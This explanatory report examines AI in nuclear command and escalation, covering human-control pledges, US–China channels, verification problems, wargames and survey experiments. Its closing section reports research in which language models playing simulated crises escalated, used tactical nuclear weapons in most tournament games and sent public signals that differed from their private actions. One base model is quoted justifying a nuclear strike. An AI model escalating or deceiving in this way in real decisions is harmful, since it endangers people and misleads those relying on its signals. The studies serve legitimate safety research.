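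Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge in August 2022. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would stay under human control, and Pakistan has endorsed the principle. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could not easily publish a pledge about them. North Korea promised in a 2022 law to strike "automatically and immediately", which suggests a launch without a human decision, though nobody outside the country knows whether a machine would be involved.

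### From the Biden–Xi statement to Shenzhen

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping made the first joint US–China statement on AI and nuclear weapons, agreeing on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Official accounts of the meeting, quoted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), add that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The leaders set up no talks to put this into practice. Within days, China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart, the first breakdown in military talks between the two countries in a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024).

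Trump and Xi took up the subject at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, where they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear policy, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Here the phrase is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

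Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September produced more specific commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". According to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

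Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose a Chinese naval drone lost contact with its controllers and rammed an American destroyer. Beijing might report this as an AI incident, treat it as a matter for the two navies, or say nothing until it knew more. If the two governments agreed on a list of example incidents, either one would find it harder to justify staying silent.

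Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing sees the emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make stability last, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University is more doubtful, arguing in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing with each other, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

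Working-level contacts did continue. Officials met in Washington on 2–3 November for the fourth session of a crisis communication working group, where they discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to China's defence ministry. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sent a principal director and the PLA a senior colonel. Officials of that rank can draft the rules for a crisis call, but their superiors would decide whether to answer one.

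The two militaries also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how well their forces had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Disagreements within the US administration were holding up the memorandum, the Russian magazine *Profil* reported on 15 November, citing the South China Morning Post.

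Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

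China's account is much more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's own remark, while the agreement it records is to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence. Neither version mentions the military memorandum.

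| Statement | Nuclear use named? | Military AI named? | Means of implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | No | No | AI Dialogue and incident channel, with a military memorandum to follow |
| Shenzhen, Bessent's account | No | Yes | None described |
| Shenzhen, China's account | No | No | None for AI |

The two accounts of Shenzhen are compatible, since human control of AI in general would include military AI. But only Bessent describes a military commitment, and its scope changes as he explains it. "Any military decisions" would cover the use of nuclear weapons and almost everything else. "Major military actions" might leave out a strike on a single Chinese radar, even if that radar is also used to detect nuclear missiles. "Involved" is also a loose term, since it would apply to an officer who approves 500 targets in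 an hour. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The 2024 statement therefore remains the only one in which both countries mention nuclear weapons and AI together. The 2026 meetings added channels that could help in a crisis but produced no new nuclear promise.

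### What is missing in Ukraine and Korea

The United States and Russia have no joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons, and their last arms control treaty, New START, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

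New START did not cover AI or the tactical weapons that Russia would be most likely to use in Ukraine. Its expiry still affects the risk from AI, because each country no longer receives declarations about the other's forces. Each must rely more on its own sensors and software to learn about those forces, and has less to check the results against.

In July 2026, Kimball was still calling for serious US–Russian nuclear talks to begin. The NPT review conference had just failed to agree on an outcome for the third time in a row, after the five nuclear powers in the treaty removed every passage that would have committed them to start negotiating. The United States said it had proposed talks among several powers on transparency and risk reduction, but Kimball considers the offer too vague. The Abu Dhabi meeting in November was about the war in Ukraine.

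When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. These notifications help American warning officers recognise a test, but not a conventional missile attack in a war, because nobody would announce one.

In Korea the problem is more basic, because the North no longer answers the South's hotlines. By mid-2024 both countries had also abandoned a 2018 military agreement that kept drones and live-fire exercises away from parts of the border. The most direct remaining route is a phone line in the border village of Panmunjom between North Korean officers and the US-led UN Command. It suits messages prepared in advance, such as the North's 2024 notice of its border works. If Seoul had five minutes to decide whether a moving launcher was about to fire, it would have to send its question through the UN Command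 to a North Korean duty officer, and then to someone in Pyongyang who knew the answer and was willing to risk giving it.

Outside pressure on North Korea to make a pledge also looks weak. After the May summit, the White House claimed that Trump and Xi shared the goal of ridding North Korea of nuclear weapons, but China did not confirm this in its statements.

### Why control of the launch is not enough

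In the spring of 2026, people handled the false report about a Chinese ship at every stage, so a rule requiring a human in the loop would have made no difference until someone checked the cargo.

A false missile warning could reach the president in the same way, if an officer with little time accepts the software's output. The president would then decide freely, as every pledge requires, but would be relying on a false warning. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what meaningful human control would consist of if leaders rely on AI assessments, or have so little time that they need AI to keep up.

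AI used for targeting can fall entirely outside the pledges. A commander who approves an AI-generated list of conventional targets is not deciding to use nuclear weapons, even if the attack destroys part of China's nuclear command network. The pledges then apply only to Xi's decision on whether to respond with nuclear weapons.

AI advice is harder to classify. The American promise on "informing" the president might apply to a program that ranks nuclear options, but would allow it as long as an adviser presents the ranking. Kimball also worries that an enemy could feed false data into the system, or that the Pentagon's plan to connect its conventional and nuclear command networks could lead software set up for conventional operations to contribute to nuclear use by mistake.

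Some of this software is already close to the nuclear forces. In March 2026 Admiral Correll told Congress that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help it analyse large streams of data. He did not say in the statement whether this includes assessing missile threats, but his account makes it hard to argue that AI stays outside the nuclear enterprise.

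The pledges still rule out, at least on paper, a fully automatic launch on a false alarm. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov could use his judgement only because the Soviet system needed a person to report the warning. The pledges keep a person like him at the final step, but they don't give that person the time or independent evidence to question the machine's output.

### Fail-safe reviews and other remedies

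A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to reduce the chance of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered a new one in 2021. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that take account of AI.

Reviewers would first have to find out where AI is used, including in ordinary intelligence systems whose output reaches nuclear commanders. They could then trace one wrong label through the chain and ask who would notice it, how long that person would have, and whether the second sensor depends on the same model as the first. Williams thinks AI may undermine three assumptions of earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately.

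The last of these is the hardest. John Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, argues for the precautionary principle in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no current simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. A review could therefore find faults but not rule out others.

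Kimball proposes firmer limits. He says that warning software that uses AI should have no physical connection to launch systems, and that planners should not use AI to choose nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war. He would also have states move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. This last measure would do the most to restore time for decisions, because a president who does not plan to launch before the warheads land can wait for proof of an attack. It would also be the hardest for a state that depends on missiles in silos to accept.

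A UN General Assembly resolution of 1 December 2025 urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will keep AI-assisted command systems under human control. Kimball proposes that they also report regularly to a standing group of government experts. The resolution is not binding, and the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers in mid-2026 on putting human control into practice.

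### The problem of verification

The main objection to all such pledges is that nobody can check them. Kimball suggests a freeze on strategic launchers, of which the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 and China about 550, counting empty silos. Satellites could monitor much of the freeze because a silo takes months to build and is hard to hide, but they couldn't detect a change to software, which a government can make in an afternoon.

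Inspections would not easily solve this. To confirm that a model only sorts data and never recommends a launch, foreign inspectors would need access to one of a state's most secret networks, and what they learned could help their own government attack it. Even full access to the code would not show whether officers check the model's output or approve all of it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity about national positions, so inspectors would not yet have a clear standard to check against.

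A pledge of human control also requires a government to give up little. Leaders rarely want to hand a decision of this size to a machine, so most would probably keep a person at the launch stage without promising anything. The pledges are therefore believable, but they are weak evidence of whether a government would accept a limit that put it at a military disadvantage, for example by slowing its targeting.

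Unverified promises can still have some effect. According to Podvig, other governments used Russia's own published doctrine to restrain it in 2022, without inspecting anything. Likewise, an American officer who objects to a new warning program can cite the president's stated policy. Citing policy works better where officers can object safely and the public can find out, so the same promises would probably have less effect in Moscow or Beijing.

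States could also focus on commitments that others can observe. China could keep the warheads for its silos in storage, though foreign intelligence agencies could only partly verify this. Crisis channels are easier to check, because each side can call the other every week and see whether anyone answers. China has let calls go unanswered before, so the memorandum would be more useful if it committed both militaries to keep the channels open during a dispute over Taiwan.

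## Wargames and survey experiments with people

Researchers can also study escalation by asking people to make decisions in an invented crisis. In a wargame, players take the roles of leaders or commanders and spend hours discussing and responding to the crisis. In a survey experiment, each person reads a short scenario alone and answers questions. The researchers randomly assign people to read versions that differ in one detail, so if two large groups answer differently, that detail is probably the reason. The study of American support for a nuclear strike on Iran was a survey experiment.

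Games show more of the reasoning behind a decision than surveys do. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told The Record that her games resemble a National Security Council sitting around a table. According to an article in War on the Rocks, games are arguably also more realistic than surveys because players' decisions have consequences, at least inside the game. But a game requires many experts for hours, so most designers run theirs only a few times.

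Neither wargames nor survey experiments give the probability of a real nuclear war. A game that begins with Chinese troops landing on Taiwan can't show how likely a landing is. Suppose 20% of such games ended in nuclear war and the chance of a real invasion that the United States resists was 5%. The chance of nuclear war by that route would then be 1%, but only if real leaders behaved like the players, which nobody can check.

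### Nuclear use in games about Taiwan

In CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated a Chinese invasion in most of 24 runs but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The rules left out nuclear weapons. Becca Wasser, one of the players, told Insinna and Katz (2022), in *‘A bloody mess’ with ‘terrible loss of life’*, that this made sense for keeping the game manageable, but that it also meant neither side had to consider whether a conventional attack might provoke a nuclear one.

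CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then added nuclear weapons to the game and ran it 15 times, with the war set in 2028. The results are in CSIS's *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing and the team playing China feared that defeat would threaten Communist Party rule. Chinese forces withdrew from Taiwan in five of the 15 runs, according to the Taipei Times. Three runs ended in what Cancian and Heginbotham call a nuclear holocaust.

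American diplomacy did much more than American nuclear threats to dissuade the China teams from gambling in this way. The United States also gained little from having more warheads. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* reports that the China teams did not take American nuclear superiority into account. The CSIS–MIT team concluded that the United States must be able to win the conventional war while offering China a way to end it without humiliation.

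Three runs in 15 is 20%, but the game was not designed to measure how likely nuclear use is. Even if the 15 runs were a random sample of all possible runs with similar players, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 48%. The finding about when the pressure peaked is more useful, because planners can learn from it which moment to worry about.

The CSIS–MIT game did not compare play with and without AI, but its result is indirectly relevant to AI. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that if the United States used AI much better than China and was rapidly winning a war over Taiwan, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. If the drones that Admiral Paparo wants for the Taiwan Strait worked as planned, they could therefore cause the crisis in which the China teams were most tempted to use nuclear weapons.

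Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, published in January 2026, describes an exercise about a war in 2030. It found strong pressure to use nuclear weapons in the region, particularly on the American-led side, but also found that the United States and China could keep a nuclear exchange below the level of all-out war. The second finding is more optimistic than the CSIS–MIT result, but one exercise can show only that limited nuclear war is conceivable, not that leaders could rely on it staying limited. The exercise is also weak evidence that a war would turn nuclear, because its designers scripted nuclear escalation three weeks into the war.

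Heritage also concluded that the United States would run short of precision weapons and of nuclear weapons for regional use. The Arms Control Association concludes from the CSIS–MIT games that the existing arsenal is sufficient, which is almost the opposite. Each organisation's conclusion fits the policy it already favoured, so a game's rules are worth examining before its recommendations.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has also run several games. In two of them (CNAS 2023), both China teams made nuclear threats at the start to keep the United States out, but neither felt a need to use a nuclear weapon early. One later fired a low-yield weapon at Guam after American attacks on the Chinese mainland, but the runs were few, and other players might easily have chosen differently. In a 2022 CNAS game broadcast on American television, the China team detonated a nuclear weapon near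 Hawaii, much as in Johnson's second story. Two more exercises, for CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024), examined nuclear coercion in a long war.

### A game about vulnerable nuclear command systems

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame that was closer to a laboratory experiment than the Taiwan games were. In all, 580 people played the same game in 115 teams, mostly of four to six. The players included officials, military officers, academics and students, and 71% were American. Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which has a nuclear arsenal equal to that of its neighbour, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region where many people share its ethnicity, then takes control of it. In the second, Other State invades and considers using nuclear weapons.

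The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a cyber exploit, a way of breaking into the enemy's NC3 that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for a while. They also randomly varied whether a team learned that the enemy had the same ability against it. This created four groups: teams with only the exploit, teams with only the warning about the enemy's exploit, teams with both, and teams with neither.

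No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second.

| Group | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

Teams that had an exploit for attacking the enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) were more dangerous than teams that feared an attack on their own. Many of the teams with an exploit became confident enough to plan a counterforce campaign, meaning an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned such a campaign, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on the enemy's NC3. A little over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. The descriptions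 of the exploit and the vulnerability were almost identical, yet players tended to trust their own weapon and play down the enemy's.

The main result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because it rests on few teams. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 28 teams, so 21% is about six teams and 11% is about three. None of the roughly 56 teams without an exploit used nuclear weapons, but the true rate for such teams could still be as high as about 5%.

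Teams with a vulnerable command system became more cautious, which seems to contradict the "use it or lose it" argument, but those teams doubted that their own weapons would work if they tried to launch. The game did not test how a leader would react to learning that AI had located all the country's mobile launchers, when the weapons still work but may be gone within an hour. It does give a reason to worry about the attacker, because software that claims to locate every launcher could produce the same overconfidence as the exploit.

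AI was not one of the variables, but some players introduced automation themselves. Several teams gave launch authority to lower commanders or to an automatic system so that they could retaliate despite the vulnerability. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". These players accepted a greater risk of accidental launch in order to deter an attack. Kim Jong Un's 2022 law and the delegation clause in his 2026 constitution address a similar fear of losing command.

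Schneider (2026) has since argued that the risk of escalation depends largely on how the network is structured. If all orders pass through one central node, disabling it becomes more attractive and deliberate escalation more likely. Complex and entangled networks make inadvertent and accidental escalation more likely. This fits the 2023 game, whose designers say an exploit as powerful as the one it featured is unlikely unless a state has a centralised system with few backups.

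The game's teams never faced a live opponent, and the second scenario was the same whatever they had done in the first. This made the 115 teams comparable, but the game couldn't show how an enemy would have responded to their plans. The group format may also have restrained players more than real institutions would. One player playing the head of state wrote that the team had "overruled and impeached" them for wanting to use nuclear weapons, an option Putin's and Kim's advisers do not have.

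### Games with an AI system in the scenario

In the autumn of 2025, a group of American congressional staff and China specialists played senior Chinese generals in a Hoover Institution game about Taiwan. Keating (2026), a journalist who took part, described it in the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. In the scenario, American forces are gathering near Taiwan in May 2026, and a Chinese naval commander wants permission to switch on a new AI hub. The hub can coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region, tell friend from foe and fire at threats. It was right 95% of the time in tests but has never been used in combat.

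The players had to advise Xi Jinping. Keating's group recommended using the system but requiring a human order before it fired. A few days later in the game, it malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel anyway, killing some of the people on board. American politicians called for retaliation, and President Trump came close to forming an alliance with Taiwan. Every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

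The malfunction was part of the game's script, so it is not evidence that such systems will fail or that a human in the loop would be unable to stop them. The finding is that the players were cautious. This is encouraging, but they were in a Washington conference room, with no real sailors at risk while they waited for an order. They were also Americans playing Chinese generals. Cunningham and Fravel found that Chinese and American specialists hold different views about controlling escalation, so an American player may bring the wrong assumptions to the role.

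Hoover's archive lists an apparently related game, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas), in which people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities decided how to use a new AI tool in a Taiwan crisis. AI is part of the scenario in these games, so they are useful for studying how people use it. They can't show whether the crisis would have been safer without AI, because that would require some teams to play without it.

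The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared how a human cabinet and an AI cabinet each handled a Taiwan crisis. China backed down against the humans, who were more aggressive early on, and invaded when it faced the more cautious AI. A single comparison can't show whether AI or chance caused the difference. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used many more expert players in a US–China game, mainly to compare them with language models.

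More experiments of this kind would help, because most exercises so far have been discussions without a comparison group. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for larger experimental games to study how AI affects people making hard decisions under pressure. Among recent work, it mentions an exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology on AI in nuclear command systems.

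### Why automation might make a nuclear threat believable

Schwartz and Horowitz study a different danger, that a leader might deliberately automate nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent. A leader who wants to use nuclear threats for conquest has trouble making them credible. If Russia seized part of a NATO country and threatened to attack anyone who came to its defence, carrying out the threat could lead to Russia's own destruction, so NATO might assume that Putin was bluffing.

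Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because the other driver then knows that the first can no longer swerve. Political scientists call this tying one's hands. Putin might do the same with a computer programmed to launch when NATO aircraft appear. His threat would be more believable because the computer would launch regardless of the risk of retaliation, and he couldn't easily withdraw the threat.

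NATO wouldn't have to be sure that the system existed. Let *q* be the chance it assigns to the system being real, *m* the chance that a real system would launch if NATO intervened, and *h* the chance that Putin would launch if the decision were his:

perceived chance of a launch = *q* × *m* + (1 − *q*) × *h*

Suppose NATO thinks there is a 10% chance that Putin would launch and a 90% chance that a machine would. Even if NATO thinks there is only a 25% chance that the machine is real, its estimate of the chance of a launch rises from 10% to 30%. The threat could therefore work even if NATO thinks it is probably a bluff, and bluffing would be tempting because it avoids the risks of a real system.

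Those risks would be severe. If an automatic launcher relied on the warning system in the earlier example, which gave a false alarm in 0.1% of checks, and checked it every hour for a month, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 51%. Requiring two fully independent sensors to agree would cut this to about 0.07%, but jamming and missile attacks would be most likely to make both fail during a month of war with NATO. A rational Russian leader would want NATO to believe the launcher was fully automatic while secretly keeping a way to stop it. NATO would know this, so it would find the claim harder to believe.

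### Schwartz and Horowitz's three experiments

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) used three survey experiments to test whether the argument works on people in Britain, which has nuclear weapons and leads the NATO force in Estonia. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Putin then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

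The researchers varied who would decide on the launch. In one version, Putin would decide himself. In the other, he announced that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the attack. British and American intelligence then confirmed that the system was on.

The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and dropped a sentence stressing that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, had 117 British members of parliament (MPs) and also left out that sentence. Because the sample was small, each MP read both the automated and non-automated versions of the threat, in random order. The table shows what changed when the threat was automated.

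| Question | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would launch if NATO intervened | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change |
| Willingness to use missiles or aircraft despite the threat | Lower | No significant change | Support about 9 points lower |
| Chance of an accidental Russian launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

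In the first experiment, 20% of respondents strongly opposed defying Putin when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Even so, 42–47% supported defying him. Automation did not significantly change how threatening respondents found Russia, or their views on military spending and nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a nuclear threat, automated or not, had already pushed those answers close to their limits.

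The MPs' answers are harder to explain. On average, they put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39% in both versions, yet they were less willing to intervene against the automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would more readily forgive backing down from a machine than from another threat by Putin.

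The result could also be partly luck. Nine per cent of 117 is ten or eleven people, and if automation had no effect, there was about a 2% chance of getting a difference this large. The MPs answered three main questions, and a strict correction for asking three would require that chance to be below 1.7%, which the result just misses. The second public experiment found no significant effect on willingness to intervene.

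*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also compares these threats with a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first public experiment, 35% thought a Russian nuclear launch likely after the vague warning and 56% after an explicit threat. Support for intervening fell from 54% to 45%. Much of the effect therefore came from making the nuclear threat explicit, whether or not it was automated. Among MPs, making the threat explicit raised average opposition to intervening by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating it added only another 0.18.

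In their August 2026 article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects of 9–13 points "meaningful but modest". They conclude that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible and more effective, though many people would not change their minds. The article says members of the public were over 13 points more likely to believe Russia would launch, but the journal paper gives 12.3 points for this and reports the larger figure for accidents. Either way, the number is a rise in people's average estimate of the chance of a launch, not in the share who expected one.

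Respondents also had less reason for doubt than a real government would, because they read in the scenario that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system. Some of the effect may reflect people accepting what they read. But if everyone had fully accepted it, they should have put the chance of a launch close to 100%. The MPs' average of 39% suggests that they remained sceptical, or expected the machine to fail or Putin to override it. A real prime minister would have months of secret intelligence, advisers who disagreed and allies to consult, and British soldiers in Estonia might be under attack.

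A review of 162 paired experiments on elites and the public, cited in the 2025 version, offers some support for such surveys. The effects on the two groups had the same direction in over 98% of cases. Larger gaps have appeared on nuclear questions, so the survey of MPs is valuable. But MPs vote on budgets and question ministers, while the prime minister and a few others would decide whether to defy Putin. No survey has included enough prime ministers to show whether they would respond as MPs do.

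Of the three cases, the logic may fit North Korea best. Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to tempt states that fear a strike on their leaders or are losing a conventional war, and they think the threat would be more believable from an autocrat who distrusts the army. Kim's promise of automatic retaliation already works somewhat like giving up the choice to back down, whether or not a machine is involved. So far he has used it to deter an attack on himself, and a threat made for that purpose is easier to believe than one made to take territory.

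They want NATO to wargame responses to an automated threat, and suggest that governments threaten sanctions against any state that builds such a system. They also favour a binding treaty against automated launch, though they admit that nobody could reliably verify compliance. Russia's May 2026 statement that human judgement plays "a decisive role" would make an automated threat awkward to announce, but a leader already willing to threaten London might make one anyway.

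### Which conflicts researchers have gamed

Most published games about nuclear escalation between the great powers concern Taiwan. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, examined Chinese nuclear signalling in a hypothetical 2032 invasion of Taiwan but included little about newer areas of warfare such as space and cyberattacks.

| Study | Scenario | Size | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS–MIT | Taiwan, 2028 | 15 runs | Not varied |
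| CNAS, 2023 and 2024 | Taiwan | Four exercises | Not varied |
| Heritage Foundation | Taiwan, 2030 | One exercise | Not varied |
| Hoover game played by Keating | Taiwan, 2026 | Several groups | Present for all players |
| National Security Institute | Taiwan | One human and one AI cabinet | Varied |
| Schneider and colleagues | Two fictional states | 115 teams | Not varied, though teams could automate |
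| Schwartz and Horowitz | Estonia, 2030 | About 1,980 people | Automated launch varied |

Public games about the war in Ukraine are rarer. The Biden administration ran simulations of Russian nuclear use, including one in which Moscow demanded that the West stop all military support for Ukraine, but the results are mostly secret. The Estonia experiments are the closest public substitute. They concern a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend, and they assume that the war in Ukraine ended in 2025. People might have backed down more readily over Ukraine, which Britain has not promised to defend.

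Korea has had the least public attention, although the South Korean and American armed forces practise for a nuclear war there in exercises such as Iron Mace. One exception is the Atlantic Council's two Guardian Tiger exercises, which examined how a war with China or North Korea could become a war with both, and how the allies might respond to a limited nuclear attack. Two exercises can reveal decisions the allies have not prepared for, such as which war should get the remaining interceptors, but not how often a war over Taiwan would spread to Korea.

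Results from the Taiwan games may not carry over to Korea, because North Korea's missiles would be much easier to destroy than China's. A Korean game could test the main AI problem there. Researchers could give some teams playing South Korea a software estimate of a 95% chance that a launcher is about to fire, and give others an estimate of 70%. Half of each group would have five minutes to decide and the rest would have 30. A third group could receive the same satellite images without a software estimate. If the teams with an estimate and five minutes struck first much more often, that would be the first good evidence on how AI might affect the use of Kill Chain in a crisis.

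## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also used large language models, AI systems trained on text, in place of human players. A model can play the same crisis hundreds of times, so researchers can change one detail and see what difference it makes. The results depend heavily on the test's setup. GPT-5.2, for example, launched nuclear weapons in every English-language run of one experiment but chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers in another.

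### Two studies from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of a single model play eight invented nations in each simulation, which covered 14 days. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, including sending messages, negotiating trade and launching a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral scenario with no incident.

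All five models escalated early, even from the neutral start, and none de-escalated significantly later. The increases were hard to predict. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. From the neutral start, about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, an average of 1.2 per simulation, since the eight nations together took nearly 600 actions in each one. The rate was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, which lacked the later training in which people reward helpful and harmless answers. One of its outputs justified a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues don't consider this version representative of commercial products, but they warn that users can undo safety training fairly easily.

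These simulations had no human players for comparison, but a study by Lamparth and colleagues did. They recruited 214 national-security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise the US president during a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Their options ranged from diplomacy to invasion but did not include nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game. The newer models resembled the experts less. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

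All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let a new AI weapon handle targeting. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, even though those priorities included avoiding escalation. This may be because protecting American lives came first on the list.

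The models were poor at imitating particular people. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. This is a problem for Peters's proposal to model Chinese decisions using profiles of individual leaders, though newer models might do better.

The cautious AI cabinet in the National Security Institute's Taiwan game also hardly changed its priorities as the crisis went on, whereas the human cabinet shifted its attention from immediate provocations to long-term strategy.

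### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers whose profiles loosely followed the Cold War. One state had better technology, while the other had a stronger conventional army and a leader who tolerated risk. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

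A turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, including its opponent's credibility and its own abilities.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could be different.
4. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.
5. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more escalatory one, to imitate a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

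The models chose from 30 described actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The figure for tactical use may be a little too high, because it seems to include every action ranked at or above tactical use, and some of the higher-ranked actions are threats, such as a "Final Nuclear Warning". In the one game outside that count, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

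| Model | Games reaching tactical use | Games reaching strategic threats | Strategic nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both through accidents | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

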